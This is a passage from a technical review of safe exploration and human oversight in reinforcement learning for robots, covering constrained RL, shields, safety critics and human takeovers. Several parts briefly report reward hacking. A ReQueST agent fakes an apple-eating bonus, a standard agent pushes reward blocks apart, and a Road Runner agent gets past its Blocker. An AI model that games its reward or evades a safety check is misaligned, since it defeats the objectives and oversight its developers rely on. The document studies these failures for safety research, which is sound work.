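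All of ReQueST's violations before deployment were mistakes by the contractors. The ratios imply at least 45 falls in each size of arena, which would be unacceptable if the contractors were driving real vehicles. Rahtz and colleagues say they didn't try very hard to prevent these mistakes and expect that more careful contractors could bring the number close to zero.

When Rahtz and colleagues removed every unsafe recording, including those of falls, and repeated the process, the agent's safety didn't change significantly. People could mark the area near the edge as bad, so the agent learned to turn back before reaching the edge. This wouldn't work for every danger. A robot holding a porcelain cup above a stone floor goes from safe to unsafe the moment it opens its gripper, so there is no intermediate state for a person to mark as bad.

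In another version, two movable blocks determined the agent's reward. The standard agent pushed them apart to keep its reward high and hardly attempted the task. Only ReQueST could do the task, although it also sometimes touched the blocks.

These are impressive results for feedback from real people, but ReQueST collected one fewer apple, and the competing methods were fairly easy to beat on safety. The standard agent had only a small penalty for falling, because larger penalties stopped it from learning the task, and none of the competing methods had a guard or a Blocker.

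The method would be hard to use on a robot as it stands. Planning a 15-second episode took about 15 minutes on 50 machines. The generated images became blurred, apples sometimes flickered in and out of view, and the scene degraded too soon for Rahtz and colleagues to test a whole episode inside the learned model. They chose the settings of their reward models by checking which agents did best in the actual arena, and acknowledge that a team couldn't do this with a dangerous real task.

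Even with human feedback, the agent learned to exploit its reward. The researchers had added a bonus for eating an apple, and they counted an apple as eaten when the predicted reward was high and then suddenly dropped. The agent learned to trigger the bonus without eating the apple by approaching it, turning sharply away, then looking back and repeating the process.

### Looking ahead before each action

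In *Look Before You Leap*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2021) use a learned model to help a Blocker detect catastrophes earlier. A Blocker that checks only the next action can stop a puck in time if it brakes instantly, but not if it needs room to stop. Before each action, their method, MBHI, predicts up to ten steps ahead under the current policy. If the Blocker flags a likely catastrophe in any of those steps, a planner chooses a safer action.

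In one task the puck moves at up to 0.025 units per step and can slow down by only 0.002 per step, so stopping from full speed takes 12 or 13 steps and about 0.16 units. Ten steps at full speed cover 0.25 units, so MBHI can detect the barrier in time to avoid it.

Xu and colleagues compared MBHI with HIRL and with agents that had no human oversight, on five simulated tasks. HIRL prevented catastrophes only in the task with a puck that could stop immediately. MBHI had almost no catastrophes in either puck task, and also reduced them for a simulated arm and a four-legged walker.

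Human oversight took about three hours for the puck and arm tasks and five for the walker. That is far less than the 170 hours in the 3D test, but the people had much less to do. They judged only whether the agent had hit an obstacle, which took about 0.1 seconds per label, while the simulator supplied the task reward. The networks received positions and speeds, not camera images.

None of the tasks includes a person, a moving hazard or a danger that takes thought to recognize, so they leave most of the difficulty of human oversight untested. The researchers also had to choose how many steps to look ahead for each task, which requires knowing roughly how early the danger begins.

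The labels were quick to collect partly because the researchers started some episodes near obstacles and hid the penalty for collisions so that the agent wouldn't learn to avoid them too soon. They also began with 100,000 random steps to train the model. These choices are reasonable in a simulator but could cause serious damage on a real robot, where collecting unsafe data to train a model may only move the accidents to an earlier stage.

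### When preparation costs more than it saves

Preparation saves human time if

$$P < K \times \Delta N \times h$$

where $P$ is the human time it takes, $K$ the number of tasks that will use it, $\Delta N$ the number of live trials it saves per task and $h$ the human time per trial. Suppose a simulator for the glass-clearing robot takes 60 hours to build and check, and saves 25 hours of supervision per task. It loses time on the first two tasks and pays for itself on the third.

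Before building anything, a team should run a short, safe pilot to find out whether the agent already reaches the reward. *Stochastic Resetting Accelerates Reinforcement Learning Beyond Random Search* (2026) tests a much simpler aid than demonstrations, returning the agent to the start at random times. In the ordinary Mountain Car valley, the agent reliably found the goal without help, and resetting brought no benefit. In a longer valley, with a penalty at every step to guide learning, the most frequent resets made performance slightly worse. The resets didn't use demonstrations, but the same caution applies to demonstrations, because an agent that already finds the reward gains little from help finding it.

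Demonstrations are usually the easiest preparation to try first, because an RLPD agent can use a couple of dozen and doesn't need special starting states. Collecting more makes sense only while they still improve the policy. Waytowich and colleagues suggest starting with demonstrations, then using interventions, then evaluations, and finally unaided reinforcement learning, moving to the next stage when performance reaches a set level or stops improving. They didn't test this order in experiments, but checking when performance levels off takes almost no effort.

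A learned model is harder to justify by the time it saves alone. It makes most sense when people can explore the surroundings safely, several tasks will share the model, and even the first accident would be unacceptable. If an accident would be unacceptable, the team may reasonably spend more hours on preparation than it saves, because the formula counts human time but not harm. If people can't collect the data safely either, the team needs to limit the agent's actions before data collection starts.

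## Restricting which actions the agent may try

Demonstrations, simulators and learned models can make accidents rarer, but the agent may still choose a dangerous action once live training starts. A team can check each action before the agent takes it, or limit the harm the agent may cause on average. Most of the theory deals with limits on average harm, which allow accidents as long as they are rare enough.

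### A limit on average harm

Constrained reinforcement learning gives the agent a cost $c_t$ at each step as well as a reward $r_t$. The goal is to find the policy $\pi$ that solves

$$\max_\pi \; E_\pi\Big[\sum_t r_t\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad E_\pi\Big[\sum_t c_t\Big] \le d$$

where both sums cover one episode and $d$ is the limit. If the glass-clearing robot incurs a cost of 1 for every glass it breaks, a limit of 0.1 allows one broken glass per ten episodes on average.

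The Lagrangian method turns the limit into a price, $\lambda$. The agent learns in the ordinary way but maximizes its reward minus $\lambda$ times its cost. After each round of training, the price changes to

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \eta\,(C - d)\big)$$

where $C$ is the average cost per episode in that round and $\eta$ sets the size of the change. The price rises while the agent exceeds the limit and falls while it stays below.

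Suppose the robot can work fast, clearing ten glasses per episode and breaking another 0.5 on average, or carefully, clearing six and breaking none. It earns one point per cleared glass, so working fast scores higher until the penalty reaches 8 points per broken glass. If the penalty starts at zero and $\eta$ is 2, each fast round raises it by 0.8, so the robot works fast for ten rounds. With 20 episodes in a round, it breaks about 100 glasses before it first slows down.

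After that, the robot works fast in one round out of five, because a fast round raises the penalty by 0.8 and a careful one lowers it by 0.2. It now breaks exactly 0.1 glasses per episode on average, which meets the limit, and it will keep breaking one glass every ten episodes on average for as long as it trains. The method is working correctly, because the best policy under this limit is to work fast a fifth of the time, which clears 6.8 glasses per episode instead of six.

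A high starting penalty would prevent the early breakages in this example, but only because the robot can already work carefully, which a real robot also has to learn.

*Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs* (Vaswani, Yang and Szepesvári, 2022) analyses an algorithm of this kind. It solves a series of ordinary learning problems with a changing penalty for exceeding the limit, and the finished policy is a random mixture of the solutions. All the algorithm's data comes from a simulator, so the limit applies only to the finished policy, not to what the agent tries while learning.

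For agents that learn by acting, the way researchers add up violations can hide some of them. In *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs*, Liu, Li and Yang (2026) subtract the limit from each episode's expected cost, add up the differences, and report the total if it is positive. With a limit of 0.1, 50 episodes at 0.2 and 50 at zero give a total violation of zero. A stricter measure from earlier work counts only the excesses and would give 5. The paper's algorithm also assigns unfamiliar actions a lower cost than the data suggests, to encourage the agent to try them. This applies the optimism of ordinary exploration to danger, which is a poor choice when the agent is near a person.

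### Growing a region known to be safe

*Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2016) presents SafeMDP, an algorithm that restricts every step the agent takes. The example is a rover exploring an unfamiliar map. Each location has a safety value, based for instance on its slope, that must not fall below a threshold $h$. These values are unknown, but the rover can take noisy measurements at its current location.

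The rover begins in a few locations that people already know to be safe. It fits a Gaussian process to its measurements. This is a statistical model that assumes nearby places are similar and gives an estimate for every location, with a range of uncertainty around it. If $l(s')$ is the bottom of that range for a safe location $s'$, the rover can add another location $s$ to its safe set when

$$l(s') - L \times \text{distance}(s, s') \ge h$$

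where $L$ is the fastest rate at which the safety value can change. With $h = 0$, $L = 0.1$ per metre and a lower bound of 0.25, everything within 2.5 metres passes this test.

The rover must also be able to reach the new location through safe ones and get back. A flat spot at the foot of a slope too steep to climb would pass the first test but trap the rover. The rover then drives to the most uncertain of the safe locations that might help extend the set, takes a measurement and repeats the process.

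The team has to know some safe starting locations, how quickly safety can change, and exactly where each action leads. Turchetta and colleagues call safe exploration "hopeless" without a safe place to start. If the team knows all three, the rover will with high probability never enter an unsafe location, and it will eventually explore everything it can reach safely, up to a chosen accuracy.

The method fails where safety changes suddenly. A glass is safe a centimetre from the edge of a table and broken a centimetre beyond it, so no useful value of $L$ describes the edge. If a person walks across the map, the rover can also no longer rely on its earlier measurements to judge what is safe.

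Murali, Deka and Baumann (2026), in *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning*, tested a faster version that replaces the Gaussian process with a weighted average of nearby measurements. They ran simulations on real terrain data from Mars, using a 40 by 40 grid in which a sixth of the cells were too steep (above 29°). Their method caused no violations, while a competitor based on Gaussian processes caused one during exploration. The exploration phase took 0.79 seconds of computing with their method and 10.73 seconds with the competitor. On a smaller artificial grid, neither method caused a violation.

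One violation is far too few to show which method is safer, especially since Murali and colleagues had to choose settings for the competing method that differed from its published ones. But the violation does show that an agent can still enter a dangerous state when its method has a safety proof. The proofs allow a small chance of failure and assume that the settings fit the terrain.

The faster method is also very cautious. With this test's settings, its uncertainty about a cell never falls below 0.08, however many measurements it takes. The safety value is minus the tangent of the slope, so the rover can extend its safe set only from slopes of up to about 25°, and this limit is lower once it allows for the distance to the next cell. Murali and colleagues acknowledge that their method expands the safe set more conservatively and needs more iterations.

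### Shields that replace forbidden actions

Some safety rules, such as "once a valve opens, it stays open for at least three seconds", depend on the order of events. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) write such rules in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about time. Before training, their software uses the rules and a simplified model of the environment to build a shield, a program that prevents the agent from breaking the rules.

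The software treats the problem as a game in which the environment can make any move the model allows. The shield permits an action only if the agent can still keep to the rules whatever the environment does next. It therefore slows a car heading for a cliff while the car still has room to brake.

A shield can give the agent a list of permitted actions before it chooses, or check the chosen action and replace it if it is forbidden. Gu and colleagues also describe projection, which picks a safe action close to the forbidden one. If the glass-clearing robot tries to move at 0.5 metres per second where the limit is 0.2, replacement might stop the arm, while projection would let it continue in the same direction at 0.2.

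Suppose the shield must stop the arm before a hand can touch it. An arm moving at 0.5 metres per second that brakes at 2 metres per second squared needs a quarter of a second and about 6 cm to stop. If hands move at up to 1 metre per second, a hand can travel another 25 cm in that time, so the shield must start braking when the hand is 31 cm away. At 0.2 metres per second, the arm stops in a tenth of a second, and the shield can wait until the hand is 11 cm away. The shield can therefore let the robot work close to people if the robot moves slowly.

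The team needs to supply the rule and a simplified model that covers everything the environment might do, but it doesn't need to know how likely each event is. If the model is right, the shield enforces the rule from the first step of training, whatever learning algorithm the agent uses. This is a much stronger guarantee than a limit on average cost.

The guarantee no longer holds if the model is wrong. A hand that moves at 2 metres per second covers 50 cm while the fast arm stops, so the shield would brake too late. The same happens if the camera misses the hand. The team could assume faster hands and keep the arm 56 cm away, but at a small table the robot might then have to stop whenever somebody sits down.

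Replacing actions can also cause a problem if training credits the safe action's result to the forbidden one. The agent then has no reason to stop proposing the forbidden action, so removing the shield after training would be dangerous. The team can record the safe action as the one taken, or it can penalize the agent for proposing forbidden actions and keep the safeguard permanently, as HIRL does with its Blocker.

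### Safety critics and thresholds

For many tasks nobody can write down a model of the danger, but the agent can learn to predict it. A safety critic is a learned estimate of the chance that an action leads to a safety violation. The Blocker in HIRL imitates a person's decisions, while a safety critic learns from recorded outcomes. Its estimate moves towards

$$c + (1-c)\,\gamma_{\text{risk}}\,Q_{\text{risk}}(s',a')$$

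where $c$ is 1 if the step caused a violation and 0 otherwise, $Q_{\text{risk}}(s',a')$ is the estimate for the next step, and $\gamma_{\text{risk}}$ is a discount factor. The agent may take an action only if its estimate doesn't exceed a threshold.

The threshold also determines how early the critic blocks the agent. With a discount factor of 0.9, the critic's estimate for an accident that is certain to happen in $n$ steps is $0.9^n$. A threshold of 0.05 blocks the agent up to 28 steps before the accident, but a threshold of 0.5 blocks it only in the last six. That would be too late for the fast puck of Xu and colleagues, which needs 12 or 13 steps to stop.

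A critic needs examples of violations, or of states close to them, which have to come from a simulator, old records or accidents. It usually can't guarantee safety, because the agent may find a high-reward action whose risk the critic underestimates, much as the Road Runner agent got past its Blocker. Gu and colleagues mention a "conservative" safety critic that aims for safety with high probability. It deliberately overestimates the risk of unfamiliar actions, which makes dangerous errors rarer but false alarms more common. At ten actions a second, a critic that wrongly blocks 1% of safe actions raises six false alarms a minute. If each one calls an operator, responding to them could take as much of the operator's time as driving the robot.

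A related method does give a bound on the risk. Majumdar, Singh and Soudjani (2026), in *Kernel-Based Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, learn a barrier function, which gives every state a score that is never negative. The score is at most $b_0$ at the start and at least $b_u$ in every unsafe state, and on average it rises by no more than $k$ per step. The chance of reaching an unsafe state within $T$ steps is then at most

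$$\frac{b_0 + kT}{b_u}$$

With $b_0 = 1$, $b_u = 100$ and $k = 0.02$, the risk is at most 5% over 200 steps and at most 21% over 1,000. The algorithm replaces any action that would break these conditions.

The team must specify the unsafe states in advance, but the algorithm learns how the environment behaves from the agent's own experience. The bound is therefore least reliable at the start of training, when the agent is also least competent. Majumdar and colleagues accept some violations so that they can handle tasks for which no perfectly safe policy exists. They report higher rewards and lower safety costs than popular alternatives in simulated control tasks, but their approach is unsuitable when a violation would be catastrophic.

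### A doorway beside a stairwell

A small grid shows the harm too much caution can do. A robot starts in A1 and has to reach B5, moving one cell at a time and never diagonally. Each percentage is a safety critic's estimate of the chance that the robot falls into a stairwell when it enters that cell.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Start | 0% | Wall | 0% | 0% |
| B | 0% | 0% | 2% | 0% | Goal |
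| C | 2.5% | 0% | Wall | 0% | 0% |

With a threshold of 1%, the robot can never enter the doorway at B3, which is the only route to the goal, so it earns no reward however long it trains.

A threshold of 3% opens the route. If the estimates are right, the chance of at least one fall in $n$ crossings is

$$1 - 0.98^n$$

which is 4% for two crossings and 45% for 30. A team that accepts a total risk of 5% can allow only two. That may be enough in such a small grid, because an off-policy agent can learn the route from one success. However, the looser threshold also opens C1, which leads nowhere useful. If the robot explores it once, the total risk with two crossings rises to 6.4%. It would be better to raise the threshold for the doorway alone, and better still to put a railing across the stairwell.

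The critic's estimate of the doorway's risk may also be wrong. If the true risk is 0.1%, the cautious threshold blocks a fairly safe route, and the robot never collects the data that would correct the estimate. If the estimate is too low, it gets corrected after an accident. Showing with 95% confidence that the risk is below 1% takes about 300 crossings without a fall, so the team would want to do most of them in a simulator or with the robot on a tether.

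The total risk can be high even if every step stays below the threshold. With a 1% threshold, a critic that counts only the immediate risk would allow a route of 20 steps that each carry a 0.9% risk of falling, but the robot would have a 17% chance of falling somewhere along the way.

### Recovering from danger and returning to the start

A safety critic can flag the agent's next action as dangerous without identifying a better one. Recovery RL, a method from 2020, therefore trains a task policy to earn reward and a separate recovery policy to reduce the critic's risk estimate. The recovery policy takes over whenever the task policy proposes an action whose estimated risk is above a threshold. With separate policies, the task policy doesn't have to balance reward against safety, and the agent's response to danger doesn't depend on what the task rewards.

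The team must train the critic on recorded examples of violations before the task begins. In general, neither the critic nor the recovery policy has a formal guarantee. For example, a recovery policy that has learned to lift the arm away from a glass may lift it into someone leaning over the table.

Leave No Trace, a method from 2017, uses a second policy to return the robot to its starting state. The agent learns to estimate how likely the return is to succeed, and when the estimate falls too low, it stops the task and goes back. This resembles SafeMDP's requirement that the rover can always get back, but the agent learns whether it can return by trial and error instead of calculating this from known movements. The team needs little advance knowledge because it only has to define the starting states. But the method doesn't guarantee a successful return, and early in training the agent will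 sometimes get stuck and need a person's help.

Automatic resets save human time as well as reducing risk. In the plan for the glass-clearing robot, putting glasses back during labelling took 4.2 hours. If a reset policy handled nine episodes out of ten, that would fall to 25 minutes.

Neither method can undo an accident such as a broken glass. The ability to return doesn't make an action harmless, since a robot can bump into a person and still get back to its starting position. A strict return threshold may keep the robot so close to the start that it never learns the task, as the 1% threshold did at the doorway. These policies also respond only to danger, so unlike takeovers that respond to a lack of progress, they won't help a robot that is safely stuck.

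### Does safety make learning slower?

A restriction can speed up learning if it removes useless actions. If a shield blocked the wrong button at ten of the lock's 20 steps, random pressing would need about 1,000 episodes instead of a million. Alshiekh and colleagues found that their shielded agents learned at least as well as unshielded ones. But in the doorway grid, the restriction made the task impossible.

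Theorists' conclusions seem to conflict. Huang, Yang and Liang (2022) state their conclusion in their title, *Safe Exploration Incurs Nearly No Additional Sample Complexity for Reward-free RL*. Vaswani and colleagues conclude that learning is inherently harder when the finished policy is not allowed to exceed its limit even slightly.

Vaswani and colleagues compare two goals. Under relaxed feasibility, the finished policy may exceed the limit by a small amount $\varepsilon$, which is also the permitted loss of reward. Under strict feasibility, it may not exceed the limit. The number of simulator samples needed, apart from constants and logarithms, is

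$$\text{relaxed: } \frac{SA}{(1-\gamma)^3\varepsilon^2} \qquad\qquad \text{strict: } \frac{SA}{(1-\gamma)^5\varepsilon^2\zeta^2}$$

where $S$ and $A$ are again the numbers of states and actions and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. The margin $\zeta$, called the Slater constant, is the distance between the limit and the cost of the safest possible policy. The relaxed figure is the same as for a problem with no limit. The strict figure is higher when the margin is small, and Vaswani and colleagues prove that no algorithm can avoid this in the worst case.

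The margin between the safest policy's cost and the limit matters because the agent only has estimates of its costs. To be sure of staying within the limit, it has to aim slightly lower, which it can do by following the safest policy part of the time. Suppose it aims 0.001 lower. If the safest policy's cost is 0.1 below the limit, the agent has to follow it 1% of the time. If the safest policy's cost is only 0.01 below the limit, the agent has to follow it 10% of the time and may lose a tenth of its reward. To keep the loss at 1%, it would need cost estimates ten times as accurate, which takes about 100 times as many samples.

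Huang and colleagues study a different task, in which their agent, SWEET, explores without any reward so that it can later plan for any reward it is given. The agent is given the cost of each action and a baseline policy whose expected cost is below the limit by a known amount, $\kappa$. It has to learn where actions lead.

SWEET calculates an upper bound on the cost of each policy by adding its uncertainty to its estimate. Until the bound for the baseline is low enough, it follows only the baseline. After that, it tries the policy it is most uncertain about among those whose upper bound is within the limit. With high probability, no policy it tries ever has an expected cost above the limit. If safety matters only during exploration, the number of episodes is about

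$$\frac{HS^2A}{\Delta^2}\left(\frac{1}{\varepsilon^2} + \frac{1}{\kappa^2}\right)$$

compared with $HS^2A/\varepsilon^2$ without a limit. Here $H$ is again the number of steps in an episode, and $\Delta$ is the same kind of margin as $\zeta$, on a scale where an episode's total cost is at most 1.

In both results, a small margin therefore multiplies the main term of the bound by $1/m^2$, where $m$ is the margin as a fraction of its largest possible value. The online bounds of Liu, Li and Yang for strict feasibility also contain this factor.

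| Margin, as a share of the maximum | Increase in the bound |
|---|---|
| 100% | None |
| 50% | 4 times |
| 10% | 100 times |
| 1% | 10,000 times |

Huang and colleagues count this as a constant factor, because the margin doesn't change as the required accuracy increases. That is normal in theory, but a team with a margin of 10% would need 100 times as many episodes, which it would hardly consider a negligible increase. Their comparison also starts from a task that needs more episodes, since the number scales with $S^2$ when preparing for every possible reward and with $S$ when learning for one. If the agent has to meet a new safety limit when it later plans for a reward, the bound grows by another factor that depends on the margin.

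The margin can't be larger than the limit. If an accident counts as 1 and the limit is one accident in 1,000 episodes, the margin is at most 0.001 and the bound is at least a million times as high. If the limit is zero, there is no margin, and the strict bounds give no finite number. These are worst-case bounds, so a real task may be much easier, but a team that can't accept any accidents can't rely on them for reassurance.

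SWEET's "zero constraint violation" also refers to expected cost, so it does not rule out accidents. Suppose the limit is 0.1, the baseline policy has an expected cost of 0.05, and another policy always causes an accident, at a cost of 1. A mixture that follows the dangerous policy in one episode out of 19 and the baseline in the rest has an expected cost of 0.1. Once the agent's estimates are accurate enough, it could use a mixture very close to this one without violating the constraint. Such a mixture helps the agent learn about dangerous behaviour at a low expected cost, but would be unacceptable if the accident were a serious injury.

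More limits can raise the bounds further. In *Primal-Dual Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* (2025), the bound grows in proportion to the number of limits under relaxed feasibility and to the cube of that number under strict feasibility. Going from one limit to five would multiply the relaxed bound by 5 and the strict bound by 125. According to the paper, the cube may come from its method of proof rather than from the problem.

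### Safety from the first episode

The baseline policy matters because an agent with no prior knowledge of its environment can't be guaranteed to avoid violations, as Huang and colleagues point out. For the glass-clearing robot, the baseline could be a slow, scripted movement that engineers have already tested. Gu and colleagues warn that a weak baseline can severely limit what the agent learns.

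*Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead allows violations at the beginning. It proves that, with high probability, they occur only in an initial estimation phase of limited length, and that every policy the agent follows while exploring afterwards is safe. This is useful if the first phase cannot cause serious harm, but near people it leaves the most dangerous part of training unprotected.

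*Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) presents a method that keeps every exploration policy within its limits by changing the policy in small steps. Each update uses at most half of the margin the agent can be confident it has. If the confirmed margin is 0.8, at least 0.4 remains after the next update. When the margin becomes very small, the method pushes the policy back from the limit.

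The guarantee holds with probability at least $1 - T\delta$, where $T$ is the number of updates and $\delta$ is the chance of error allowed at each. For 1,000 updates and an overall guarantee of 99%, $\delta$ has to be 0.00001. Longer training therefore requires more certainty at every update, which usually means more data from people.

### When people change the conditions

These guarantees can fail as people get used to the robot. Suppose a shield assumes that hands move at up to 1 metre per second, which was true when people were wary of the arm. After a week in which the shield always stops the arm in time, people become more confident and start reaching past the arm at twice that speed. The shield's model of how people move is then wrong, so its guarantee no longer holds.

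*A survey on deep reinforcement learning for human-robot interaction* argues that a barrier with a fixed margin fails when a partner's behaviour keeps changing. It also warns that combining methods may not help much, because the same change in behaviour can make them all fail at once. For example, a safety critic trained on cautious hand movements would misjudge faster ones for the same reason the shield would.

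A team can keep measuring how fast people move and widen the margin when they speed up, though this slows the robot. It can also add a protection that doesn't depend on predicting people's behaviour. For example, the controller can limit the arm's force to a level that can't injure a hand, even if the shield brakes too late.

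## Human takeovers during training, and learned substitutes for them

Shields and safety critics step in when an action looks dangerous. A person supervising a robot also takes over when it is stuck but not in danger. *UniIntervene* (Deng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) attributes most of the human work in this kind of training to such stalls. A learning algorithm can use the record of what the person did during each takeover to improve the policy, and some recent systems also use it to learn to take over in the person's place.

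### What an agent can learn from a takeover

Suppose a robot is pressing a plug against the rim of a socket, 2 mm too far to the left. The operator takes the controls, moves the plug to the right and lets go.

In HG-DAgger, a method from 2018, the operator decides when to take over. The policy then learns by imitation rather than from a reward, so it copies the movement to the right and can't discover that another movement works better. ThriftyDAgger, a later imitation method, calls the operator when it estimates that the situation is unlike its training data or that the attempt is likely to fail, and it tries to keep these calls within a budget.

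RLIF uses the takeover itself as a training signal. It penalizes the robot's last step before the takeover, and reinforcement learning then makes such steps less likely. Lin and colleagues point out that the operator's own movement doesn't have to be nearly optimal. The operator must still time takeovers well, because the robot learns to avoid whatever makes this operator step in.

HIL-SERL treats the correction as experience. The operator's steps go into both the store of demonstrations and the store of training experience, while the robot's own steps go only into the second. Half of each training batch comes from each store, so training draws corrections more often. If the first store holds 2,000 steps and the second 10,000, it draws each correction step six times as often as a step the robot chose. The robot then learns from the task reward how useful the movement to the right was, and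 can replace that movement with a better one.

### One HIL-SERL training run

Luo and colleagues used HIL-SERL to teach a robot arm to insert a memory card into a motherboard. The card has to line up with narrow openings on both sides of the slot. Slightly too much force tilts it in the gripper, and too little leaves it sticking out.

The run starts with training a classifier to provide the reward. An operator steers the robot through the task and typically records about 200 examples of success and 1,000 of failure. The classifier learns from these to recognize a finished insertion. Such classifiers are generally more than 95% accurate, but small errors matter because the classifier judges every step. If it mistook one failure in 100 for a success, and its errors were independent, about two in five 50-step episodes would contain a false reward. The operator may therefore record extra examples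 of the cases the classifier gets wrong.

The operator then records 20 to 30 demonstrations, and training begins. Each episode starts with the gripper at a random position within a set area. At first the operator takes over often and shows the robot how to finish from various positions. Later a short nudge is usually enough. Luo and colleagues found that the policy improved faster when the operator made specific corrections and otherwise let the robot explore.

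The intervention rate was the share of steps in an episode under human control, averaged over the last 20 episodes. It fell during training and eventually reached 0%. After 1.5 hours of training, the policy inserted the card in all 100 test attempts.

The table compares HIL-SERL with HG-DAgger on some of the tasks. HG-DAgger had the same number of training episodes and about as many takeovers.

| Task | HIL-SERL training time | Success, HG-DAgger | Success, HIL-SERL | Time per attempt, HG-DAgger | Time per attempt, HIL-SERL |
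|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory card | 1.5 hours | 29% | 100% | 8.3 s | 4.8 s |
| Picking up and inserting a USB plug | 2.5 hours | 26% | 100% | 13.4 s | 6.7 s |
| Pressing a cable into a clip | 1.25 hours | 95% | 100% | 7.2 s | 4.2 s |
| Car dashboard, two arms | 2 hours | 41% | 100% | 20.3 s | 8.8 s |
| Timing belt, two arms | 6 hours | 2% | 100% | 9.1 s | 7.2 s |

HIL-SERL also succeeded in every test on the other tasks, and only the timing belt task took more than 2.5 hours of training. After 100 successes in 100 attempts, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3%.

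HG-DAgger's intervention rate didn't fall steadily, and its policies didn't get faster, whereas HIL-SERL's discounted reward favours quicker attempts.

To test how much the corrections mattered, Luo and colleagues removed them and increased the number of demonstrations to 200. Success fell to 48% on the memory card task and to zero on the dashboard task, but still reached 100% when the robot had to flip an object in a pan. They also used no corrections when they taught a robot to whip a block out of a Jenga tower, because a person couldn't usefully correct such a movement, and the robot succeeded every time. Corrections seem to help most in tasks where the robot has to keep adjusting to what it sees.

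The robot also learned some behavior on its own. When somebody forced the gripper open halfway through a task, the robot, running a finished policy, picked the object up again and continued. Luo and colleagues attribute this recovery to the robot's exploration during training.

### How good people's corrections are

HIL-SERL's results don't show whether the operator's corrections were good, because reinforcement learning can make up for poor ones. Teegavarapu and colleagues measured the quality of corrections in their study of eight people familiar with controlling robots remotely. Each person supervised a simulated arm on three tasks while it trained in the same way as HIL-SERL. This gave 24 training runs, with about 2,000 episodes and 200,000 steps.

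The researchers needed a standard to judge the corrections by, so they separately trained an expert policy for each task. Its value function, $V^*$, estimates how close a state is to success. They used it to measure the robot's progress over the last $k$ steps:

$$V^*(s_t) - V^*(s_{t-k})$$

Just before takeovers, the robot's individual actions were about as good as at other times, but its progress had usually levelled off or reversed. People were reacting to a prolonged stall rather than a single bad action.

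Teegavarapu and colleagues turned this into a simulated supervisor that is likely to step in when progress falls below a threshold. They tested how well it predicted human interventions they had not used to set it up.

| Rule for predicting an intervention | Share of real interventions it found | Share of its predictions that were right |
|---|---|---|
| Progress has stalled | 60.6% | 17.5% |
| The current action is poor | 44.9% | 11.4% |
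| Random, at the human rate | 8.4% | 8.4% |

Stalled progress was the best predictor of the three, but more than four in five of its predictions were wrong. Evidently, either people tolerate many stalls or the value function indicates stalls where people see none. A simulated supervisor may still be useful for comparing algorithms. Tests with this one ranked six learning methods in the same order as tests with four real people, though the tests with people covered only two tasks.

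Once people had control, their action was better than the one the robot would have taken in only 51.8% to 69.9% of corrections, according to the expert's values. A coin toss between the two actions would score 50%. After a correction, the robot would have needed on average 3.16 times as many steps to reach the goal as after the best possible action, compared with 1.91 times as many for human demonstrations. In 30.1% of takeovers, the robot ended up further from success than it had been at the start.

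These figures may make the corrections look worse than they were. People and the trained policies sometimes preferred different solutions, such as gripping an object from the left or the right. The expert's values come from a policy that learned its own way of doing the task, so they may be too low for a person who took another good route. The participants also worked from two camera views, with controls that couldn't rotate the gripper, so somebody standing next to a real robot might do better.

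Even so, the study gives good reason not to copy corrections uncritically. A takeover is fairly good evidence that the robot was not making progress, but much weaker evidence that the person's exact movement was right.

### Rewarding corrections without rewarding mistakes

Teegavarapu and colleagues designed Q-OIL to use corrections as hints about where to explore. It adds a small bonus, $b$, to the reward for every step a person controls. The robot becomes more likely to try similar actions, and the task reward then shows whether they work.

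With a single value function, or critic, this idea would reward the robot for making mistakes, because some of the bonus would spread back to the mistake that made the person step in.

Suppose the bonus is 0.1, the discount factor is 0.97, and a person takes over for ten steps. Once the policy has learned to prefer the person's actions, the bonuses add up to

$$0.1 \times (1 + 0.97 + \dots + 0.97^9) \approx 0.88$$

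at the first step of the takeover. The robot's mistake just before it then gains $0.97 \times 0.88$, or about 0.85, from the bonuses alone. Completing the task earns a reward of 1, so the mistake looks almost as good as a success.

Q-OIL avoids this by training two critics. The task critic learns from the task reward alone, and the optimistic critic adds the bonus:

$$Q_{\text{task}}(s,a) \leftarrow r + \gamma\, Q_{\text{task}}(s',a')$$

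$$Q_{\text{opt}}(s,a) \leftarrow r + b\,\mathbf{1}_{\text{person}} + \gamma\, Q_{\text{task}}(s',a')$$

Here $\mathbf{1}_{\text{person}}$ is 1 if a person controlled the step and 0 otherwise. The policy follows the optimistic critic, but both critics take the value of the next step from the task critic, which contains no bonuses. In the example, each corrected step gains 0.1 and the mistake gains nothing. As takeovers become rarer, fewer of the steps used in training carry a bonus, so the bonus has less influence.

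In a test on a 20-by-20 grid, a single critic spread the bonus to every square the agent had visited, and the agent got stuck. With two critics, the agent reached the goal. On simulated robot arms, two critics worked about equally well with bonuses from 0.01 to 0.5, whereas a single critic did worse as the bonus grew.

Q-OIL also did better than five other methods when four people supervised simulated robots in a total of 48 training runs. HIL-SERL and RLIF failed to learn the tasks within the limit of 8,000 steps for one task and 12,000 for the other. On a real arm, Q-OIL's success rates were 10% to 50% higher than those of the competing methods, with almost 30% less human effort, but one person supervised all of that training.

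The clearest test of the bonus used a two-armed robot with a pretrained policy and compared Q-OIL with the same method without the bonus.

| Task | Success without the bonus | Success with Q-OIL | Human control without the bonus | Human control with Q-OIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Putting a bottle into a backpack's side pocket | 0% | 50% | 25.2% | 18.1% |
| Pouring coffee beans from a test tube | 30% | 70% | 23.8% | 10.7% |

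The coffee result comes from only ten test episodes per method, so the true difference could be much smaller. The backpack result comes from 30 and is more convincing.

Q-OIL's advantage depends on people making mistakes. When Teegavarapu and colleagues used a simulated supervisor that always succeeded, methods that only imitate corrections did about as well as Q-OIL. A team with a very skilled operator may therefore gain little from the second critic.

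### Filtering corrections and leaving room to improve on them

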